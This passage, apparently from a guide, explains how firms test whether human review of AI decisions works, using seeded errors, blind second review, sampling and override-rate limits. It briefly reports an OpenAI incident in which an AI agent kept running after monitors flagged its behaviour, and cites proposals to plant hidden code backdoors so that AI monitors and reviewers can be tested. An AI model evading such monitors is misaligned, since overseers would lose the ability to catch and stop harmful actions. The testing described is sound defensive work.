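Software can still approve a claim without a clinician, so clinicians spend their time on the decisions that can deprive a patient of care. The hiring managers in the ICO's case study instead spent their time on the candidates they might accept.

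Other states passed similar laws in 2025, but their wording differs in important ways. Nebraska bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial, which apparently still allows a doctor to agree with a recommendation from software. Texas bars an automated system from making a denial "wholly or partly", which leaves less room for such a recommendation. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement.

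These laws might not have helped Lokken, even in his own state, because federal rules govern most of what Medicare Advantage plans do. Those rules require an appropriate health professional to review a denial based on medical necessity. In 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told plans that software may help predict the length of a stay, but the prediction alone cannot justify ending a patient's care.

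California's law describes what the clinician must consider but sets no minimum review time, so an insurer could still give a licensed doctor hundreds of files an hour. To show that the doctor made the decision, the insurer would need evidence such as which records the doctor opened and a reason specific to the patient. Patients may also struggle to enforce a state law themselves. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California explained that federal law generally displaces state claims about the improper processing of benefits under insured employer plans.

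### Appeals as a second review point

On appeal, the patient or doctor can point to the mistake and send evidence that the first reviewer lacked. The insurer should give the appeal to someone who did not make the first decision. It should also decide quickly, because a patient who wins after two months may already have gone home without the care.

In June 2026 the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. These facilities provide nursing and rehabilitation, often after a hospital stay. The data came from 19 insurers that covered 29.3 million people, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. In June 2024 the insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18%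 of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

*OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, from the American Medical Association, reports the inspector general's conclusion that some patients were initially refused care they needed. That conclusion is sound, but the figures don't show what share of all denials were wrong. Out of every 1,000 denials, 180 led to an appeal and 171 to a reversal, so the 95% reversal rate covers only appealed denials. If every reversal corrected an error, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 17%, if the 820 denials nobody appealed were all right, to 99%, if they were all wrong.

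The "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict has a weak basis. It comes from the complaint's allegation that patients won about 90% of appeals, but only about 0.2% of patients who were denied coverage appealed. For every 10,000 denials, that means about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

### Two insurers with the same reversal rate

People who appeal also differ from those who don't. A patient with a strong case is more likely to have a doctor who urges an appeal, while a very ill patient with nobody to help may give up even if the denial is wrong. Suppose two invented insurers each deny 10,000 claims, and their appeal reviewers always reach the right answer:

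| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of wrong denials that patients appeal | 18% | 2% |
| Successful appeals | 180 | 100 |
| Correct denials | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of correct denials that patients appeal | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Unsuccessful appeals | 45 | 25 |
| Reversal rate on appeal | 80% | 80% |
| Error rate among all denials | 10% | 50% |

Insurer B makes five times as many wrong denials as Insurer A, but it has the same reversal rate and fewer appeals. Perhaps fewer customers appeal because its letters are hard to understand or its appeal form is 12 pages long. A manager who judged the two by the number of appeals would prefer the worse insurer.

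A reversal rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the first decision. The American Hospital Association reports that in a companion study, insurers reversed 43% of the inpatient rehabilitation denials that patients appealed, with rates ranging from 14% to 86%. An insurer with an 86% reversal rate may make worse first decisions or have appeal reviewers who are more independent.

Appeals are still useful evidence of particular mistakes. The insurer can record whether each reversal came from an error on the original file, new evidence or a wish to avoid a dispute. Forty reversals for the same kind of misread scan would justify rechecking every similar denial, including those nobody appealed. To estimate the overall error rate, the insurer would need to re-examine a random sample of all its denials.

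### Complaints and the ombudsman

At the invented lender, a person reviews the AI-drafted complaint decision before the letter goes out. UK financial firms normally have eight weeks to send a final response. The letter must explain that a dissatisfied customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers. The customer usually has six months to do so. If the customer accepts the ombudsman's decision, it binds the firm.

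The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, which can differ from what the lender's policy allows. Suppose the policy permits a late fee whenever a payment arrives after the fifth of the month. A customer pays late because the lender's app failed, and the model correctly follows the policy and drafts a decision to charge the fee. A reviewer who compares the draft only with the policy will approve it, and the ombudsman may then rule against the lender. The reviewer needs the customer's account of events as well as the policy.

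Ombudsman decisions have the same weakness as other appeals, since many customers never take a complaint to the ombudsman. UK firms must also look for the root causes of complaints. If the app failed for 3,000 customers and 40 complained, the lender should consider refunding the other 2,960 without waiting for them to ask.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A chatbot's answer can do harm before anyone at the firm has read it. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But the reply linked to a page that ruled out the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

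In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to a bank's chatbot that misstates a fee.

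A warning that AI can make mistakes may help a defendant in other circumstances. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host who sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings and to the fact that the journalist hadn't believed the claim. But that case was about a general-purpose chatbot, and a customer has much better grounds for trusting a company's own chatbot about that company's refunds.

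The FCA makes a similar distinction between providers of general-purpose AI and regulated firms. In October 2026 it called on the providers to add clear disclaimers to financial answers, Mondaq reports, while regulated firms remain subject to its existing rules. It also warned these firms against relying too much on a person to step in. If staff repeatedly have to correct the same bad answer to customers, the firm should consider changing the AI or how it uses it.

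### Overseeing a chatbot without approving every reply

Suppose an airline's chatbot has 3,000 conversations a day, with eight replies in each. At 30 seconds a reply, approving all 24,000 would take 200 hours, or about 27 people working seven and a half hours each. Customers would also have to wait for every answer, which removes most of the reason for having a chatbot. The airline can combine four other measures:

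| Measure | What the airline does | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on topics | Lets the chatbot quote approved fare rules but not promise a refund | A customer phrases a refund question in a way the filter misses. |
| Handover rules | Transfers customers who mention a death, ask the same question twice or ask for a person | The chatbot gives a clear, wrong answer and the customer leaves satisfied. |
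| Sampling | Has staff read 300 random conversations a week, plus extra ones about refunds | Customers have already acted on the answer. |
| Redress | Honours the wrong answer and searches its logs for others who received it | Nobody has noticed the first error. |

If one conversation in 1,000 contains the wrong bereavement rule, the chatbot misleads 21 customers a week, but a random sample of 300 conversations has only a 26% chance of including any of theirs. Reviewers are more likely to find the mistake in the extra conversations about refunds.

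A chatbot can hand a customer over to a person only if someone is available. That person should also receive the conversation so far, so that a bereaved customer, for example, doesn't have to explain the death again. If the office is closed, the chatbot can take a message instead of guessing at the answer.

Redress matters to customers when they decide whether to use AI. In research for the FCA, the most important factors were protection if something goes wrong (32%) and evidence of accuracy and reliability (30%), according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026). Some people also wanted to be able to opt out and reach a person.

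### Outcomes under the Consumer Duty

Since July 2023, the UK's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including suitable products, fair value, information customers can understand and support that meets their needs. Firms must monitor these outcomes and act when customers do badly.

A record that a person approved every letter is therefore only part of the evidence. The lender also has to know whether customers received the right compensation, understood the decision and could get help without unreasonable effort. It might ask 100 customers to explain their letters in their own words. If 30 think accepting £50 means they can't go to the ombudsman, the letter needs rewriting even if every sentence is accurate.

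The Mills Review left the Duty unchanged, but firms told the review they needed more guidance on how to demonstrate outcomes when an AI system adapts each customer's experience. When every customer receives a different explanation, the lender can't test one letter and assume the rest are equally clear.

Firms must pay particular attention to vulnerable customers, whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. The FCA lists four causes: health, life events (such as bereavement), low financial resilience and limited capability (such as poor literacy). In its 2024 survey, about half of UK adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability. Referring all of them to a member of staff would defeat the purpose of automation, and many would not want it. A firm has to find out what help each customer needs, such as large print or more time to reply.

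Some customers tell the firm about a health problem when asked. Others give only hints, such as "since the operation I can't get to the branch". A keyword search for "hospital" would miss that sentence, though a language model might catch it. The model could also infer an illness that the customer doesn't have, so a person should check with the customer before the firm records it. The firm should also make sure that a note made to help a customer doesn't reduce their credit score.

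Customers who give up are the hardest to identify. A customer who can't follow the chatbot's answer may close the window, and the lender may record the conversation as resolved because there was no handover or complaint. A few days later, the lender could phone a sample of customers whose conversations ended this way and ask whether they got what they needed.

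## Testing whether a review point works

The lender has assumed that its reviewers catch 60% of wrong complaint drafts, but nobody there has measured the rate. By the earlier cost-benefit formula, reviewing every draft would gain the lender about £25,000 a year if reviewers catch 60%, but nothing if they catch 49.5%.

A review point is a control, so the lender can test it as an auditor would test a payment approval, first for its design and then for its operation. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) propose this for AI agents in drug development. They want companies to rate a system's risk before relying on any human review, and then to validate the review along with the rest of the workflow.

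### Whether the reviewer could see the error

A reviewer near the end of a process may be able to reject an implausible recommendation but have no way to notice that the system failed to retrieve a document several steps earlier. Burugupalli and colleagues consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm.

The lender needs no statistics to check whether reviewers have the information to catch errors. Someone takes 50 past errors, sits at a reviewer's screen and looks for anything that would have exposed each one. Suppose the screen shows the draft letter and the account but not the customer's emails, and 10 of the 50 errors concerned promises staff had made by email. Reviewers would miss about a fifth of the errors, however careful they were.

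The procurement manager who renewed the payroll contract was in a worse position, because the renewal form included nothing from the audit report. There is no point in measuring how often that manager catches omitted findings, because the rate has to be close to zero.

### The ceiling that an override rate sets

A firm that knows its override rate and roughly how often the model is wrong can calculate the highest catch rate its reviewers could have:

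*catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate*

Suppose 4% of the lender's 10,000 drafts are wrong and reviewers change 1% of all drafts. Even if every change corrected an error, they would catch 100 of the 400 errors, or 25%. At £600 an error, those 100 changes could save at most £60,000, while the reviewers' time costs £90,000. At a 1% override rate, the review would therefore lose money whatever the model's error rate.

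The error rate is an estimate. If 16 of 400 sampled drafts were wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 6.4%, and the ceiling from 16% to 40%.

A high override rate proves nothing either, because it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Here are three possible teams, assuming that every unnecessary change makes a correct draft wrong:

| Team | Drafts changed | Errors corrected | Correct drafts spoiled | Catch rate | Wrong decisions sent |
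|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 288 (2.9%) | 240 | 48 | 60% | 208 |
| B | 288 (2.9%) | 100 | 188 | 25% | 488 |
| C | 1,000 (10%) | 40 | 960 | 10% | 1,320 |

Team A is the lender's team as assumed so far. Team B has the same override rate, but its reviews leave customers worse off than no review at all. Team C changes one draft in ten at random, and its figures would look best to a manager who worried only about rubber-stamping.

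Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, argues that a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That is fair if the person has seen enough cases to have encountered some errors. The UK's ICO was more careful in a 2019 blog post. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, it wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. The lack of evidence matters because a reviewer who agrees with an accurate model is usually right.

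An expert who re-examines the 288 changed drafts can tell team A from team B. The lender could also have reviewers record their own decision before they open the draft, which Ghanem lists as a condition of effective review. If reviewers initially disagree with 8% of drafts but change only 1%, they are deferring to the model in seven out of eight disagreements. They may be right to defer, but the lender can then examine those cases.

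### Time per case

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief, which contains two wrong figures. One compares the brief with the source documents, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. On a productivity dashboard, the second analyst looks nearly six times as productive.

Lijo also tested an AI reviewer that checked AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. A wrong figure then got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true error rate. Human reviewers may react differently, but a firm should be cautious about telling them how accurate the model is, especially if the number comes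 from the supplier.

Very short review times are the most informative. If opening the account and reading the complaint takes at least four minutes, a reviewer who approves a draft in two minutes cannot have done both. The lender should look at individual times as well as the average, since a reviewer who spends 28 minutes on half the drafts and two minutes on the rest still averages 15. Long times are weak evidence of care, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

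When outputs take effect unless a person objects, the important measure is the time until the harm stops. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours, but a log of response times alone would have shown only an excellent three-minute response.

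### Seeding errors in the complaint queue

The lender can measure the catch rate directly with seeded errors. It takes closed complaints with outcomes that experts agree on, plants mistakes in the drafts and mixes those drafts into the reviewers' queue.

If reviewers catch 36 of 60 seeds, their catch rate matches the 60% the lender had assumed, but with so few seeds the result depends a good deal on luck. The table gives 95% confidence intervals by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, and the yearly gain from review at each end of each interval if the other figures stay the same.

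| Seeds caught | Catch rate | 95% interval | Yearly gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 60 | 60% | 47% to 71% | −£5,000 to £53,000 |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% | £2,000 to £47,000 |

With 60 seeds, the interval includes 49.5%, so the lender still can't tell whether the review pays. With 100 seeds it can, but only just. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many seeds, so greater precision soon becomes expensive. But reviewing 100 seeds takes only 25 hours, which costs £900, not counting the work of preparing them.

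The lender should spread the seeds over the year, at about two a week. If it put all 100 into one week with 200 real drafts, more than a third of the queue would be wrong. Reviewers would probably catch a larger share of the errors than usual, since people notice common errors more easily than rare ones.

Seeded errors in the reviewers' queue test only the reviewers. If software decides which drafts they see, the lender should also seed errors before that step. In the earlier example, the software sent reviewers 300 of the 400 wrong drafts, and they caught 180. They therefore caught 60% of the wrong drafts they saw, but the whole process caught only 45% of all wrong drafts.

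Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose the same kind of test for companies that use AI agents to develop AI. They suggest planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and reporting the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

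### False images in airport baggage

Some industries have been seeding errors for decades. Schwaninger and Wales say the principle predates airport screening, and cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of people monitoring radar and industrial inspectors. US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions.

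Airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether the item was added. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added item.

The largest set of results comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million false images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. While the images were still challenging, about 100 per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They consider this enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 for decisions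 with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took 159 to 324 images per person, depending on the period.

Each of the lender's two reviewers gets only 50 of the 100 seeds. If one catches 34 and the other 26, two equally good reviewers would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in ten. The lender can use the results to judge the review point, but they are a poor basis for deciding who gets a bonus.

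Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did well on false images also did better in the covert tests. Across all the covert tests, screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than for the false images. The scores were useful for comparing screeners, but they overstated how many real threats the screeners would find. The lender should likewise expect its 60% to overstate how many real errors its reviewers will find.

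### Seeds that are too easy or too familiar

The overstatement may arise partly because many false images look wrong. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images in which the software had added the item to loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag.

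In a complaint queue, the equivalent might be a spelling mistake of a kind the model never makes, or a fee for a product the lender doesn't sell. Reviewers could learn to spot these signs and score well without opening the account. To avoid this, the lender could choose a wrong outcome for the complaint and have the model write the whole letter to match.

The seeds also need the right mix of errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. People also struggle with omissions, so if the lender plants only wrong dates and amounts, it won't learn whether its reviewers notice when a draft ignores half of what the customer complained about.

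Copying mistakes the model has actually made is a good start, although it leaves out any that nobody has found. To check whether seeds are realistic enough, Ghanem suggests dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the model's own errors by their miss rate on independently seeded errors. A ratio of 1 means they miss both equally often. If the lender's reviewers miss 40% of the seeds but 60% of the model's own errors, the ratio is 1.5. They then catch only 40% of the model's own errors, and the review loses about £23,000 a year despite the encouraging test. Ghanem reports no measurements of this ratio.

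Even good seeds become less useful over time. The airport replaced at least 10% of its false images each year, but the average score still rose, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. When nearly everyone scores close to the maximum, the test no longer separates good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise in scores came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

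The lender can check whether reviewers have learned to recognise the seeds by mixing new ones with old ones. If reviewers catch 80% of the old seeds and 60% of the new, they have probably learned the old ones from earlier reviews or heard about them from a colleague.

### Seeding a live queue without harming customers

Missing a false gun harms nobody because there is no gun in the bag. But if a reviewer approves a seeded complaint draft, the lender could send a real customer a wrong decision. At a 60% catch rate, reviewers would approve 40 of the 100 seeds. The system therefore has to stop every seeded draft after the review, whatever the reviewer decides. Using fictional customers whose accounts cannot receive letters or payments is safer still. If the lender bases these customers on real complaints, it should disguise the personal details.

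The system should reveal a seed as soon as the reviewer commits to a decision. Otherwise a conscientious reviewer may spend an hour trying to phone a customer who doesn't exist. Immediate feedback also helps reviewers learn from what they missed. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as false images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports no false image in it. The lender therefore shouldn't tell reviewers that a draft is real, since a real draft can also be wrong.

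Staff should know that the queue contains seeds and what the lender will do with the results, because secret testing could damage their trust in the lender. The drawback is that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think such tests plausibly overstate detection in real work. But if two seeds a week keep reviewers alert all year, customers benefit. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, lists a similar exercise as an option called "mystery shopping", in which a firm supplies deliberately misleading information to make sure that reviewers' input is meaningful.

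### Blind second review

Seeded errors test how reviewers handle invented mistakes. To find the model's own errors, the lender can have a second person decide a complaint from the original file, without seeing the AI's draft or the first reviewer's decision. Lijo recommends a blind audit of work completed with and without AI, so that a firm can tell whether people using the tool let through more errors than people working without it.

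Suppose an expert has re-examined the 288 drafts that the lender's reviewers changed and found 240 good corrections. The lender still needs to know how many errors the reviewers missed among the 9,712 drafts they approved. Second reviewers decide 300 of these cases, chosen at random, and five of the approved drafts turn out to be wrong. The true share of wrong drafts among those approved could be anywhere from 0.7% to 3.8%, or about 70 to 370 missed errors a year. The catch rate is therefore between 39% and 78%.

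That range is wider than the one from 60 seeds, even though the lender decided 300 complaints to get it. Roughly matching the precision of 100 seeds would take about 1,200 blind decisions, or 600 hours at half an hour each. The advantage of blind review is that the errors are real. A firm that can do both could use seeds to measure the catch rate often and blind review to check, perhaps once a year, that the catch rate for real errors is similar.

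Two people can disagree without either making an error. If careful reviewers reach different outcomes on 10% of complaints, the second person will disagree with about 30 of the 300 decisions, of which only five are wrong. A third person should settle each disagreement without knowing who made which decision. The comparison can also count a shared error as a success, for example when the lender's training misstates the fee rule and both reviewers apply it wrongly.

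### Sampling the cases that nobody reviewed

Suppose the lender lets 5,000 low-risk drafts skip review, then checks 300 at random and finds no errors. As with the bank's closed money-laundering alerts, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, so errors could still affect up to about 50 customers. If 1% of the drafts were wrong, a sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no errors.

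In general, if a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Drug researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. If 30 of the lender's 300 drafts were for customers writing in a second language, the error rate for those customers could still be as high as 10%.

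*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that anyone who reports no problems should also explain how thoroughly they looked. If the lender's checkers catch only 60% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 gives about as much evidence as finding none in a perfect check of 180, and the upper limit on the error rate rises to 1.7%.

The same arithmetic shows how many drafts a firm would need to audit before stopping a review. Lijo works through a case in which checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below that, a firm would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. The lender's break-even rate is 3.3%, so it would need 90 drafts with no errors. Its middle band of complaints, where 2.5% of drafts are wrong, would pass this test only one time in ten, even though its true error rate is below break-even. For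 that band, the lender needs a larger sample that allows for a few errors.

The test sample should also include cases that people have already reviewed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in the US food assistance programme. When the AI found fewer of the errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing only the cases it flagged, and 25 reached it by also doing ordinary review of the unflagged cases. But nobody checked the flagged cases a second time, so the combined approach was more vulnerable to people failing to correct a flagged error than to the AI missing one.

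### Comparison with later outcomes

Later events sometimes show whether a decision was right, such as when a borrower repays or defaults, or an ombudsman overturns the rejection of a complaint. These outcomes can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to seed and that two reviewers would both have made.

Like appeals, outcome data usually covers only some of the decisions. A lender sees whether the applicants it accepted repay, but not whether those it refused would have. A bad outcome can also be due to luck. A sound loan may fail because the borrower falls ill, so the reviewer should be judged on the information available at the time.

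Outcomes are almost useless as a test when the events are rare. Suppose a low-risk supplier has a 1% chance of a serious data breach in a year and a medium-risk supplier has a 3% chance. If all 192 of the insurer's "low" ratings are right, it should expect about 1.9 breaches a year among those suppliers. If 30 of them should be "medium", it should expect about 2.5. The insurer could wait many years without being able to tell the difference, so a year with no breaches is poor evidence that anyone is reading the audit reports.

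### What to record

The ICO expects firms to log each override with its reason, document how they sample cases and how much error they will tolerate, and report the results to senior managers. For the complaint review, the lender's record might look like this:

| Entry | Complaint review, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Catch wrong outcomes and amounts before the letter goes out |
| What reviewers see | Draft, complaint and account, plus customer emails since March |
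| Versions | The model, prompt, complaints policy and set of seeds in use |
| Workload | Two reviewers, 20 drafts each a day |
| Minimum catch rate, set before the test | 49.5% |
| Test | 100 seeds over 12 months, including 25 omissions |
| Result | 60 caught (95% interval 50% to 69%) |
| Changed drafts | 240 errors corrected and 48 correct drafts spoiled |
| Weakness | Reviewers caught only 8 of the 25 omissions |
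| Decision | The head of complaints keeps the review and adds a check for omissions |

The minimum catch rate has to be set before the test, because a manager who sees a result of 45% first may well decide that 45% is acceptable. The record should also include the number of spoiled drafts. If that number rose from 48 to 90 a year, the gain from the review would disappear even if the catch rate stayed at 60%.

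### When to test again

A test result applies only to the model, workload and people that produced it. Ghanem would repeat the test after every change of model or supplier, including further training of the same model. A new version may make errors that are fewer but harder to spot, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them than the old test showed. The lender's contract should require the supplier to announce updates, or the lender may not know a retest is due.

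A rise in volume is another trigger for retesting. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of false-image data in which screeners' detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. If the lender's reviewers go from 20 drafts a day to 40, last year's 60% is no longer much of a guide to their current performance.

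A lender has good reason to test again when its review staff change, when it redesigns the screen, or when it adds a new type of loan. Staff changes matter most in small teams. If one of two reviewers leaves, the lender loses half of the people it tested.

The override rate is useful as an alarm. The lender's reviewers normally change about 24 drafts a month, so a fall to 10 would probably not be chance. The model may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking carefully, and a new batch of seeds would help to show which. Thirty seeds would be enough to reveal a fall in the share reviewers catch from 60% to 20%, but not a fall to 50%.

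### Strengthening, moving or removing a review point

If reviewers miss errors they could have seen, the lender should strengthen the review. In the 2026 test, reviewers caught only 8 of the 25 omissions, compared with 52 of the 75 other errors. The lender could have them list the customer's points before opening the draft letter, then check that it addresses each one. Testing again with new seeded errors would show whether this helped.

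If reviewers couldn't have seen the errors, more time or training won't help, and the review has to move to a point where they can. The insurer would move its check on the payroll firm from the renewal form to the point where an analyst has the audit report open.

Removing a review is reasonable if its drawbacks still outweigh its benefits after the lender has tried to improve it, the law doesn't require it, and another check would reveal a rise in errors. The review of low-risk complaints meets these conditions, because reviewers there would spoil more drafts than they corrected. The lender would keep sampling these complaints and decide in advance at what error rate to reinstate the review. The ICO suggests having a fallback ready, such as a return to manual checks, with an agreed period for developers to fix the system.

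Failing the test is more serious when the law requires the review. The lender can strengthen the review or, where UK law allows, treat the decisions as automated and provide the required safeguards. If its reviewers took no real part in earlier refusals, it may also have to contact the customers who were refused and offer them human intervention.
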